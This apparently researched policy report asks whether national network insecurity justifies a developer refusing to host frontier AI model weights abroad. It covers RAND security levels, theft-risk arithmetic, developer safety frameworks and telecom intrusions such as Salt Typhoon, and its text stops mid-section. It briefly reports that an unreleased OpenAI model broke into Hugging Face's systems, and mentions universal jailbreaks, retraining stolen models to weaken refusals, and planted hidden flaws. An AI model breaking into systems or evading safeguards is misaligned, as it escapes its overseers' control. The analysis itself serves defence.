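# National network security as a condition for hosting frontier AI model weights

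## What is being hosted, and what is the national network?

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models in large data centres. Training produces a set of files containing the model's weights, the numbers it learned. Anyone with the weights, suitable computers and ordinary software can run the model without the help of its developer, the company that trained it. The developer decides where to keep copies of the weights.

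Some governments and their advisers want frontier models to run on their own territory, in data centres whose operators (the hosts) would then hold a copy of the weights. One reason a developer may refuse is that it judges the national network to be permeable, meaning that a capable hostile state can get in and stay there undetected. The national network consists of the telecoms carriers, cables, government systems and remote-maintenance links around the data centre. The strength of this reason depends first on what the developer would be putting at risk.

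### Why a copy is as good as the original

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each request, the computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers of weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Software for this arithmetic is widely available. Differences in how well models write code or do chemistry come mostly from their weights, which are digital and can be copied exactly. Copying leaves the owner's file in place, so there is no missing file to reveal the theft.

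Developers log requests, block dangerous ones and close the accounts of abusers. These controls run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy of the weights run elsewhere. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes the weights themselves, so a stolen copy keeps that training, but whoever holds it can retrain the model to weaken the refusals.

The American research organisation RAND explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief who has a model's weights still needs computing power for inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests. The thief also needs the model's architecture, or how its layers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights. A thief avoids the cost of training and pays only for inference. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's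 Gemini Ultra, against an inference cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. Later models have overtaken both, and training has become more expensive. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) put the cost of training some new models above $1 billion.

Developers have to protect their research know-how as well as their weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for RAND, compares the two, with know-how covering training recipes, architectures and ways of selecting data. A stolen weight file gives an adversary a working capability at once, while stolen know-how lets it build future models if it has the chips, data and engineers to do so. Know-how is also harder to secure, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation, whereas weights can be kept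 in one place. Stolen weights also become outdated as the developer trains a successor.

### How large the file is

The file's size is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the storage each one takes. A trillion parameters at one byte each come to one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. At two bytes each, a common precision in training, the same model takes two terabytes. Developers often use quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, to shrink the file with some loss of accuracy.

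Models with public weights show how far the rounding can go. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) describes a model of about 750 billion parameters that takes up 337.6 gibibytes (about 360 gigabytes) on disk and runs on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold all the weights at once.

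Outsiders mostly have to guess the size of the leading closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates a model's minimum size by comparing how much well-known text it has memorised with how much models of known size have. In tests on 16 open models, the estimates never exceeded the true size, but they fell short by unpredictable amounts, reaching 86 per cent of the true size for some models and far less for others. "About a terabyte" is therefore a fair order of magnitude for a frontier model, but outsiders should not treat it as a measurement.

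RAND counted size as a help to the defender because a file of terabytes is easier to watch or stop on its way out than a short document. But size gives less protection against an attacker who can stay hidden for months. A terabyte takes about two and a quarter hours to cross a network link at one gigabit per second, and most of a day at a tenth of that speed. Quantization shortens the transfer by shrinking the file.

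### What training, research and inference each put on a site

A data centre that trains a frontier model holds nearly all of the developer's secrets. It stores many successive versions of the weights, because engineers save the model at intervals in case a run fails. It also holds the training data, the training code and much of the know-how behind it. Internal research needs less hardware but exposes a similar range of secrets, because staff adjust finished models, study their internal workings and test ideas for the next one. A data centre used for inference holds the finished weights, the software that serves them, and users' requests and the model's answers as they pass through.

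*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that builds on RAND's work, sorts these activities by whether they require direct access to the weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the study of a model's internals all do. Much other research does not, and can run elsewhere. The draft also counts a model's inputs and outputs among the assets to protect. An attacker could use poisoned inputs to plant a hidden flaw in the model, or use its outputs to train an imitation.

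Inference matters most to a country that wants to use AI more than to invent it. The Tony Blair Institute advised Britain to deploy frontier models widely rather than join the race to train them. An inference site needs the weights but not the training data or most of the recipes, so a large part of the developer's secrets can be kept elsewhere. The site still holds some valuable know-how, including the methods that make a model run fast and cheaply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

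### Three ways for a country to get a frontier model

The most common arrangement is remote access. Users send requests over the internet to servers abroad, either through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An intruder who controls the national network puts users' data and accounts at risk, but the weights never enter the country.

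Under a second arrangement, the weights are kept at a local site run by the developer or a large cloud company. The building may be the company's own, or it may be a colocation site, where several firms rent space and share power, cooling and connections. Local staff handle the hardware, but much of the control comes from the company's systems elsewhere. The developer keeps control of the machines but has to worry about everything around them. Plans for such sites are a poor guide to where weights will end up. OpenAI withdrew from Stargate UK, a project in north-east England, in April 2026. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, from Information Matters, cites a Guardian report that some £20 billion of the project's £30 billion headline figure was only "potential".

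The third possibility is a site that the host both owns and runs. RAND called this on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation operates the model independently. Open-weight models already work this way. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* notes that anyone may download the model and run it on their own infrastructure, and a catalogue page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* names a Dell server to run it on. Open-weight models also run on machines their developers did not pay for. One analyst in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* sees this as a way for Chinese laboratories short of chips to use other people's computing capacity.

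Guarding a copy of a model's weights is pointless once they are public, so RAND left such models out of its study. With a closed model, the developer has to give the host the weights and trust it to keep them secure, and can no longer see what people do with the model. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, said that running weights locally lets users keep their data from the developer but limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

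### Why hosts want the weights on their soil

Speed is the simplest motive and probably the weakest. A signal takes at least 60 milliseconds to travel by cable from London to the American east coast and back. That delay matters for a trading system or a voice assistant, but hardly at all for someone waiting half a minute for a model to draft a contract.

Data residency, the requirement that certain data stay inside the country, is a stronger argument. The Tony Blair Institute named national security, health care, finance and nuclear power as fields whose data might be too sensitive to send abroad. A local site with a foreign owner only partly meets the requirement because, according to House of Lords Library material, American authorities can demand data from American providers wherever they store it.

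Continuity of access is another concern. The Tony Blair Institute warned that if computing power ran short, even trusted partners might serve their own economies first. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) presents a white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski that urges Britain to deploy frontier AI locally as protection against a "foreign kill switch". That fear grew after an American order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a supplier might also run out of money.

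A site on home soil may still be under foreign control. The Oxford Martin School estimated in *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) that the United Kingdom hosts around 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over around 0.1 per cent. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and operate it through a control plane, the software that starts, stops and configures machines remotely. If those companies or their governments restricted access, said Amro Awad, one of the researchers, the servers in Britain "could become unusable". The figures do not show how many of the machines hold frontier weights.

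Britain is better placed than most countries. Another Oxford study, reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, counted 132 cloud hubs with AI capabilities worldwide, 75 of them in the United States, China and the European Union. The only hubs in South America were in Brazil, and the only ones in Africa were in South Africa.

Continuity therefore gives a host reason to prefer the third arrangement, since a foreign operator can't switch off a site only if the host runs it itself. That arrangement also requires the most from the developer. Much of the disagreement over hosting comes from this mismatch, which better security alone does not remove.

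### The layers of the national network

No single body runs a national network, and much of it has nothing to do with AI. Companies called carriers own the long-distance fibre and the equipment that directs traffic over it. They hand traffic to one another at exchanges, which are buildings full of interconnected equipment. Data centres tend to gather near exchanges, so a few buildings can matter to many sites. *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from CITP, a British centre for research on trade policy, counted 218 of the country's 348 data centre sites in London, and linked the clustering to interconnection points and to finance that depends on fast links.

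Encryption should stop a carrier from reading the traffic on its lines, but the carrier can still see which addresses communicate, when, and how much they send. It is less clear whether encryption is enough against the strongest states over long distances. Thiergart and colleagues list links between protected sites as an open question, even with several approved encryption devices in a row.

International traffic mostly travels through undersea cables, which connect to the land network at landing stations on the coast. A country may have dozens of these stations or only one or two. A host can seldom choose who else has access to the cable, and an operator at the far end is subject to another government.

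Staff phones belong on the list, although no data centre would count them as its equipment. An engineer's phone may approve logins, carry messages about faults and reveal who works at the site and when. It connects through the national mobile network, and the engineer takes it home every evening. RAND pointed to the Triangulation attack, in which spyware infected the iPhones of employees at the computer security company Kaspersky.

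Government systems are relevant because a state holds a lot of information about a sensitive building. Its planning office may have the floor plans, its customs service may have records of imported chips, and its security service may have the staff's vetting files. An intruder in those systems can learn about the site without going near it.

Grid control means the computers that balance supply and demand for electricity and switch parts of the grid on and off. A data centre can have its own generators, but few run for long without the grid. An attacker who compromises grid control threatens a model's availability more than the secrecy of its weights, because a power cut stops the model but does not by itself let anyone copy the weights.

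The management network is the closest of these layers to the machines. It is the set of separate links through which staff and suppliers configure, update and repair a site's equipment, often from another city or country. The control plane that the Oxford Martin School described works over such links. To be useful, the links must give their users real control over the equipment, so an intruder who takes them over may gain the same control. Unlike a landing station or a power grid, the management network can largely be designed by the developer or the host. How much the national network matters depends largely on how many of the other layers a site can be built to treat as untrusted.

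### RAND's five security levels

Whether a site is secure depends on who is attacking it. Most later work on protecting weights uses the scale introduced in RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level should stop. The descriptions of the attackers' resources below come from that report, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them in July 2026.

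| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the attacker's operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets; capable groups making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money and skill but much more access |
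| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A thousand specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

RAND writes that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations. For SL5, it writes only that one could plausibly claim this. RAND also estimates that the leading states can each mount more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-class ones.

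RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts in security and AI and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and military takeover. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND placed defences against each method in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

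The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered its lists of measures as a starting point, not as a complete standard or compliance regime. It also judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology of mid-2024. Other groups have since begun to write standards based on the levels. The definitions of the levels have lasted better than the lists of measures, but they don't show what any developer does today.

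The national network becomes relevant at SL4. According to RAND, attackers in its two highest classes have state resources that the three lower classes lack, such as legal cover and the "interception of communication infrastructure". A developer that calls a country's network permeable is in effect saying that such attackers are already inside it.

None of RAND's five levels sets out to measure protection against the state where the weights are hosted. RAND mostly assumed that the attacker would be a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret. It warned that organisations would find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a record of cyber or physical operations within their own borders. A developer that sends weights abroad has to consider the host state as a possible attacker, and that state has police, courts and lawful access to the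 building.

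## Why would a developer refuse a host?

A developer does not have to explain why it keeps its weights out of a country. The security case for refusing has four steps: nobody can reverse a theft, one stolen copy is enough, the thief escapes the developer's controls, and the developer may break its published promises. The first three are strong. The fourth is weaker because the promises cover less than one might expect.

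### From one theft to an uncontrolled model

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights the way a company can replace a stolen password, because the stolen copy works without any further contact with the developer and the thief can copy it again. According to RAND, a leading model had leaked beyond recovery at least once, and perhaps twice, by 2024. RAND cited press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak required a hostile state or a break-in. Meta had been sharing its model with approved researchers when a copy appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

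An attacker can steal the weights from any one site, so the developer has to protect all of them. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to bypass an organisation's main defences. If a thief publishes the weights, guarding the remaining copies becomes pointless. An intelligence service would more likely keep its copy secret. The developer would then still have to protect the other copies from everyone else, but it would already have lost the model to the kind of attacker it had most reason to fear.

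Stolen weights also come without the safeguards that run on the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and intelligence on who is trying to do so. Under the 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic told its testers to measure dangerous abilities on versions of the model without safety training, because someone might steal the weights.

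People can get unguarded use of a model without stealing it, and for some dangers theft may not be the most likely route. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it argued that the weapons risk it was concerned with came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered them more likely to get that access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft. This argument holds for large numbers of amateurs but not for a state, which needs only one copy for its own staff. The developer can also find and repair a jailbreak, but it can do nothing to a stolen copy on someone else's machines.

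### The weakest site

Each additional site that holds the weights raises the chance of theft, and one poorly secured site can add more risk than many well-secured ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer keeps its weights at ten sites, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of theft in a given year. The chance of no thefts that year is 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent, which leaves about an 18 per cent chance of at least one.

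| Illustrative set of sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Nine sites at 2% | 17% |
| Ten sites at 2% | 18% |
| Nine sites at 2%, one at 20% | 33% |
| Nine sites at zero, one at 20% | 20% |

Raising one site's risk to 20 per cent lifts the total to 33 per cent. The developer could not offset this by spending more on the other nine sites. Even if they were perfectly secure, the total risk would still be higher than with ten ordinary sites, as the last row of the table shows. If the same risks persisted for three years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 45 per cent with ten ordinary sites and 70 per cent if one of them were the weak site.

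Real sites are not independent, because they share software, suppliers and staff, and one flaw may open several at once. For a given set of site risks, this overlap lowers the total. If a single shared flaw accounted for all the risk at ten sites, the total would be 2 per cent, not 18. But a site at 20 per cent would then raise the total tenfold. An intruder at the weak site may also find passwords or connections that lead to the others, raising their risks too. In both cases, the weak site accounts for most of the total risk. Anthropic makes the same point about its own systems in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and safety goals, where it calls security "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link".

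### A break-even rule

A developer could still accept a risky site if the site paid well enough. Call the yearly gain from hosting there *G*, the loss from a theft *L*, and the increase in the yearly chance of theft *d*. On average, hosting costs the developer *d* × *L* a year in expected losses. It comes out ahead only if *G* is larger than that, which gives the rule:

*d* < *G* / *L*

If a site would gain the developer $500 million a year and a theft would cause a $50 billion loss, the developer should accept the site only if it adds less than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of theft. These figures are also illustrative.

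A new site adds slightly less than its own risk, because in some years a thief would have succeeded elsewhere anyway. If the developer's existing sites carry a total risk *R*, a new site with risk *p* adds *p* × (1 − *R*). For the developer with ten ordinary sites, an eleventh at 2 per cent adds about 1.6 percentage points. That raises its expected losses by about $820 million a year, against a gain of $500 million, so it should refuse the site even though it is as secure as the ones it already has. A site at 20 per cent would raise expected losses by over $8 billion a year.

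Under the formula, a new site adds less risk when the existing risk is higher. A developer whose weights are already easy to steal therefore adds little risk by being lenient about hosts. Being strict makes sense only if the developer guards its other copies well, and it cannot assume that it does, because domestic sites have weaknesses of their own.

*G* is also easy to get wrong. It should include only what the developer earns by placing weights at the site beyond what it would earn by serving the same customers remotely. If a country would spend $450 million a year on remote access and $500 million on a local copy, the gain is $50 million, and the break-even point falls to a tenth of a per cent.

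### What the rule leaves out

The largest omission is harm to people other than the developer. Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, argues that companies currently bear only a fraction of the damage a compromised AI system could do. His example is a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to prevent the attack. If a theft cost the world $500 billion and the developer $50 billion, a rule that counted everyone's losses would cut the acceptable risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But such a rule would also have to count the benefits to the host country's hospitals, firms and government, of which the developer receives only part. The case for strictness is strongest for models that could do great harm at a distance, because the losses to others are then most likely to exceed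 the benefits to others.

Averages also don't distinguish a bad year from a loss that ends the company. A developer that loses $50 billion may not survive the hundred years it would take for gains to offset the loss. A cautious board would therefore want a wider margin than the rule requires.

Nobody can measure the risk of theft precisely enough to tell a site with a yearly risk of 0.8 per cent from one with 1.5 per cent. Even RAND's scores for the feasibility of each kind of attack were rough averages of expert opinion. Experience helps little, because thefts may go undetected. A developer will therefore tend to sort sites into rough classes and reject the doubtful class. A country's reputation for weak networks can count heavily when a developer does this, even if a particular site is more secure than the reputation suggests.

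### What the developers have promised

Developers also have reason to be cautious because placing weights at a poorly secured site could break the commitments in their published safety frameworks. In some places, these frameworks also serve a legal purpose. How much they restrict hosting depends on their wording, which Anthropic has loosened since 2025.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In it, Anthropic unilaterally promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the safeguards and security controls it applies to its most powerful models. For the whole industry, it recommends stronger security, roughly in line with RAND's SL4, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to create new biological weapons or automate the work of large research teams. SL4 is meant to stop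 standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no clause on host countries or third-party data centres, but two of its procedures would apply to a hosting deal. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships. Anthropic also commits to keeping its practices in line with the descriptions in its regular Risk Reports, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy departures. Storing a copy of the weights at a markedly less secure site ought to count as a noteworthy departure, although Anthropic could redact the details from the public version of the report.

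The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was more explicit, requiring the company to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. If Anthropic could meet neither the standard nor an equivalent interim measure, it would delete the weights. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace of AI development.

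But even under the stricter version, a weak national network mattered little. The security standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most ordinary insiders and state programmes that attack broadly. It left out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, which are the attackers that make a permeable network worrying. Placing weights in a country exposed to such a state would therefore not, by itself, have broken the promise. Today's policy still uses the ASL-3 name but doesn't restate the list of attackers, so an outsider can't easily tell which attackers the standard now covers.

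The host itself is a harder case, because Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay posted online while the 2025 wording was in force, starts from the premise that weights are at most as secure as the company whose computers hold them. The essay argues that the promise had to cover espionage by the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic probably could not withstand it. That conclusion depends largely on whether a company that controls a building can also control the data inside its machines. The premise is sound either way, and it applies with more force to a host the developer hardly knows.

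Many of the controls behind such promises also depend on the developer running the systems. A non-binding Anthropic plan from October 2024 described giving staff only temporary access to weights, requiring a colleague's approval and a hardware key each time, and planting fake weights to expose intruders. A developer can enforce these controls on its own machines, but if the host runs the site, its administrators would have to enforce them against themselves.

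In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its security goals because it was building more of its own. It aims to complete a strong majority of its planned improvements by July 2027. It describes these as goals, not firm commitments, and says it cannot assure a specific level of protection against future attackers.

OpenAI describes more of its measures but does not tie them to a level of attacker. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers encryption of unreleased weights in storage and in transit, approval by several people before anyone gets access, detailed logs, and inspections of the infrastructure that hosts the weights. It does not specify a RAND security level, a host country or a third-party host. The document also serves as OpenAI's official framework under a California law on frontier AI and as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice,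 so a departure from it could draw attention from regulators as well as critics.

OpenAI's other main document, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in certain dangerous fields until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, notes that High capability triggered security controls in all three main fields but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had determined that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for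 hacking.

In the clearest public comparison for Google DeepMind, from 2025, Nevo reported that the company planned only SL2 security, under version 2.0 of its framework, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, but not crime syndicates or insiders. The figure shows how low a published target could be, but developers revise these frameworks often, so it doesn't establish what Google does in late 2026.

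Anthropic's current policy and OpenAI's governance framework commit each company to protections but let it judge whether a given site provides them. Neither document would stop a developer from hosting abroad, so a developer that cites its framework as a reason to refuse is relying mostly on its own judgement.

### Do weights go stale first?

Critics of refusal can point out that stolen weights lose value quickly. Developers replace their best models every few months, so a thief who spends a year breaking in may get a model that customers no longer pay for. On this view, the loss in the break-even rule should be much smaller than an estimate based on training cost.

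For commercial losses that is largely right. Suppose, again for illustration, that the loss from a theft halves every six months. After a year the $50 billion loss has shrunk to $12.5 billion, and if the gain stays the same, the break-even point rises from 1 to 4 per cent. But the gain would also shrink, because a host will pay less for last year's model. If both shrink at the same rate, the break-even point stays at 1 per cent and the decision does not change.

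The harm to others fades more slowly. A model that can help a novice make a known chemical weapon can still do so after its successor comes out. Better defences reduce the danger, as does the release of equally capable open-weight models, after which a theft adds little. A thief also wants the model while it is still new, and a permeable network makes that easier because an intruder who is already inside does not need a year to break in. The same intruder can wait for the next model and steal that too.

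The short shelf life of model weights is a better argument for hosting older models at a site with doubtful security than for hosting the newest ones there. As a compromise, a developer could place an older model at the site once similar abilities were freely available, and keep its frontier model elsewhere.

### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can benefit from a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, it sends the model a large number of requests and trains its own model on the answers. Three American security agencies alleged in September 2026 that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, had distilled American models on an industrial scale. One objection to refusing a host for fear of theft is that it achieves little if rivals can already gain so much from a model's answers.

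Distillation lowers the value of theft. If rivals can get half the benefit of a model from its answers, the developer loses only the other half when the weights are stolen, and the break-even point in the earlier example doubles to 2 per cent. RAND's study covers mimicry of a model's weights as well as outright copying.

Stealing the weights still gives an attacker much more than distillation does. A distiller needs its own model to train, the computing power to train it and a steady supply of answers from the developer's model, and the resulting imitation may be weaker in areas where the distiller asked few questions. It also has to work through channels the developer can watch, where the developer can limit requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights skips the training, gets the original model and can study its internals.

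A developer worried about distillation has another reason to keep control of the servers, because handing weights to a host would make distillation easier. A host that runs the model itself can generate as many answers as its chips allow, and the developer will not see the requests. An intruder in the host's systems could do the same without moving the weight file.

### What refusal costs

The commercial objection is harder to answer. Refusal gives up revenue, and the refused government can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own hardware the same week. A government worried about a foreign kill switch would prefer that to any contract with an American company. Once its ministries and firms have built their systems around such a model, they may not switch to an American one later.

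Refusing a host could also harm the public. Users who switch to an open-weight model are no longer subject to the developer's monitoring and bans, so a refusal meant to keep dangerous abilities under control could lead more people to use models that nobody controls. Anthropic gave a similar reason for loosening its policy, arguing that restraint by one company achieves little if less careful ones take its place. Nevo sees the same pressure on security spending, because a company that invests heavily by itself falls behind rivals that do not.

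A developer can refuse to place weights in a country and still sell to it. Remote access brings in much of the same revenue without putting the weights at risk. If the country adopts an open-weight model instead, the developer's own weights are no easier to steal, because the country has no copy of them. And if the closed model is better, some customers will accept remote access to get it.

The argument "If we don't host, someone worse will" could justify almost any site, since there is nearly always someone worse. Anthropic allows itself to make a similar comparison between its risks and those of other developers. But when the comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the Risk Report that relies on it. A similar rule seems about right for hosting, so that a developer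 can consider the argument without leaving the judgment to its sales team alone.

Developers sometimes accept commercial costs for the sake of security. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic delayed its next frontier model in November 2026 to give researchers time to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if progress by January fell short. A six-week delay is a limited sacrifice, but refusing to host a model in a country can last for years, and its effect depends on what the country wanted. A government that mainly wants good answers from a model loses little if the model runs abroad. A government that wants a model no foreigner can switch off can't get that through remote access, so it is the most likely to turn to open weights. It is also asking the developer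 for the most trust.

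## How can a weak national network expose the weights?

Refusing a host is justified only if a weak national network helps a thief. The weights sit on machines in a data centre and seldom leave it, so an intruder inside a phone company still has to reach a machine or a person with access to the file, copy it, and get a terabyte or so out of the building before anyone stops the transfer. A compromised network helps most at the start of the theft, by revealing who works at the site and how the site connects to the outside world, and at the end, by carrying the stolen data away. The steps in between depend mainly on the site's own defences.

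In the published reports on carrier intrusions, intruders stole call records, conversations and passwords, but not model weights. The case for each route therefore rests partly on what intruders have done in telecoms networks and partly on a judgement about how well an AI site would withstand the same methods.

### What Salt Typhoon reached

The best-documented case is Salt Typhoon, the security industry's name for a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine large American telecoms and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. It also targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, said the intruders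 had taken customers' call records, the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and some information subject to court-ordered police requests. Chinese officials denied the allegations, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

The fullest official account of such intrusions is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries issued that August. It draws on investigations in several countries up to July 2025 (CISA, 2025) and dates the campaign to at least 2021. The agencies found that the intruders took over routers, the machines that direct traffic through a carrier's network, and changed their settings to keep a way back in. The intruders used the routers to copy customers' traffic and collect administrators'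 passwords. They also moved into other networks over the trusted links that join carriers to one another and to their customers. This activity only partly overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon, so 2021 is not a firm date for the first break-in at any American carrier.

The agencies had seen the intruders exploit publicly known flaws and weak passwords, but no flaws that were still unknown to the equipment's makers. Ordinary maintenance would have closed many of these gaps, so a would-be host can close similar ones in its own network. But the state behind the intrusions presumably had better methods that it did not need to use.

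The campaign targeted 80 countries and more than 200 organisations in the United States, according to FBI figures cited in a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

### Are the intruders out?

In December 2024, about half a year after the investigation began, officials first confirmed that Salt Typhoon still had access to American networks. They did not yet know how far the intrusion went, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). By May 2025, industry representatives said that the carriers had removed the hackers. People familiar with the investigations were unconvinced, according to the interviewer who questioned the FBI's Brett Leatherman in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025). In mid-2025, Leatherman described the hackers as "largely contained"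 and "dormant" in the networks, in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official: Salt Typhoon 'largely contained' in telecom networks*. Dormant hackers may be able to become active again.

AT&T and Verizon say that their networks are secure. Both told Cantwell's staff that the security firm Mandiant had assessed them, but they would not hand over the assessments. Cantwell is campaigning for tougher treatment of the carriers, and they may have legal reasons to withhold the documents, so the refusal does not prove that attackers are still inside. The US telecoms regulator conceded in November 2025 that attackers were still exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*. CyberScoop's *FBI: Threats from Salt Typhoon are 'still very much ongoing'* (2026) takes its headline from an assessment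 that an FBI official, Michael Machtinger, gave in February 2026. He was describing the threat from the group, which could continue even if every carrier had expelled it. The public evidence better supports the claim that the attackers have been contained than the claim that they have been removed.

It is hard to prove that the intruders are gone because they prepare for discovery. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they keep several ways in and often break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone has noticed them. Closing one way in may only warn them. The agencies advise defenders to map the whole intrusion first, where they can, and then close every way in at once.

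T-Mobile seems to have expelled the hackers who got into its network. Its security staff searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024, found a compromised system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and physically cut the system's cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The company largely avoided a wider breach because it caught the intrusion early. Carriers in the same country can therefore differ a good deal in how easily the same attacker can penetrate them.

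A hostile state may also have a foothold in a network without having broken in. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a bipartisan report from the US House of Representatives, which found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States and tied these footholds to Salt Typhoon. The firms had also kept space in data centres, despite federal crackdowns. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners don't know what it contains, so a network's presence in a route is weak evidence that its owner took part.

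### Carriers in other countries

The August 2025 advisory reports the same activity in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Other carriers have reported serious intrusions that may be unrelated. In July 2025, South Korean investigators concluded that attackers had first planted malware in 2021 at SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier. The company noticed only in April 2025, after the attackers had taken nearly 27 million subscriber records. These included the secret keys that SIM cards use to identify themselves to the network, which could help a thief impersonate a subscriber's phone.

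In February 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency disclosed that UNC3886, a group that security companies link to China, had targeted all four of the country's main carriers. The group got into parts of their networks and took a small amount of technical data. The agency found no sign that the group had stolen customers' records. For the public, this was a much smaller loss than South Korea's, but technical data about a network may be more useful than a list of subscribers to someone planning a further intrusion.

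### Traffic between sites

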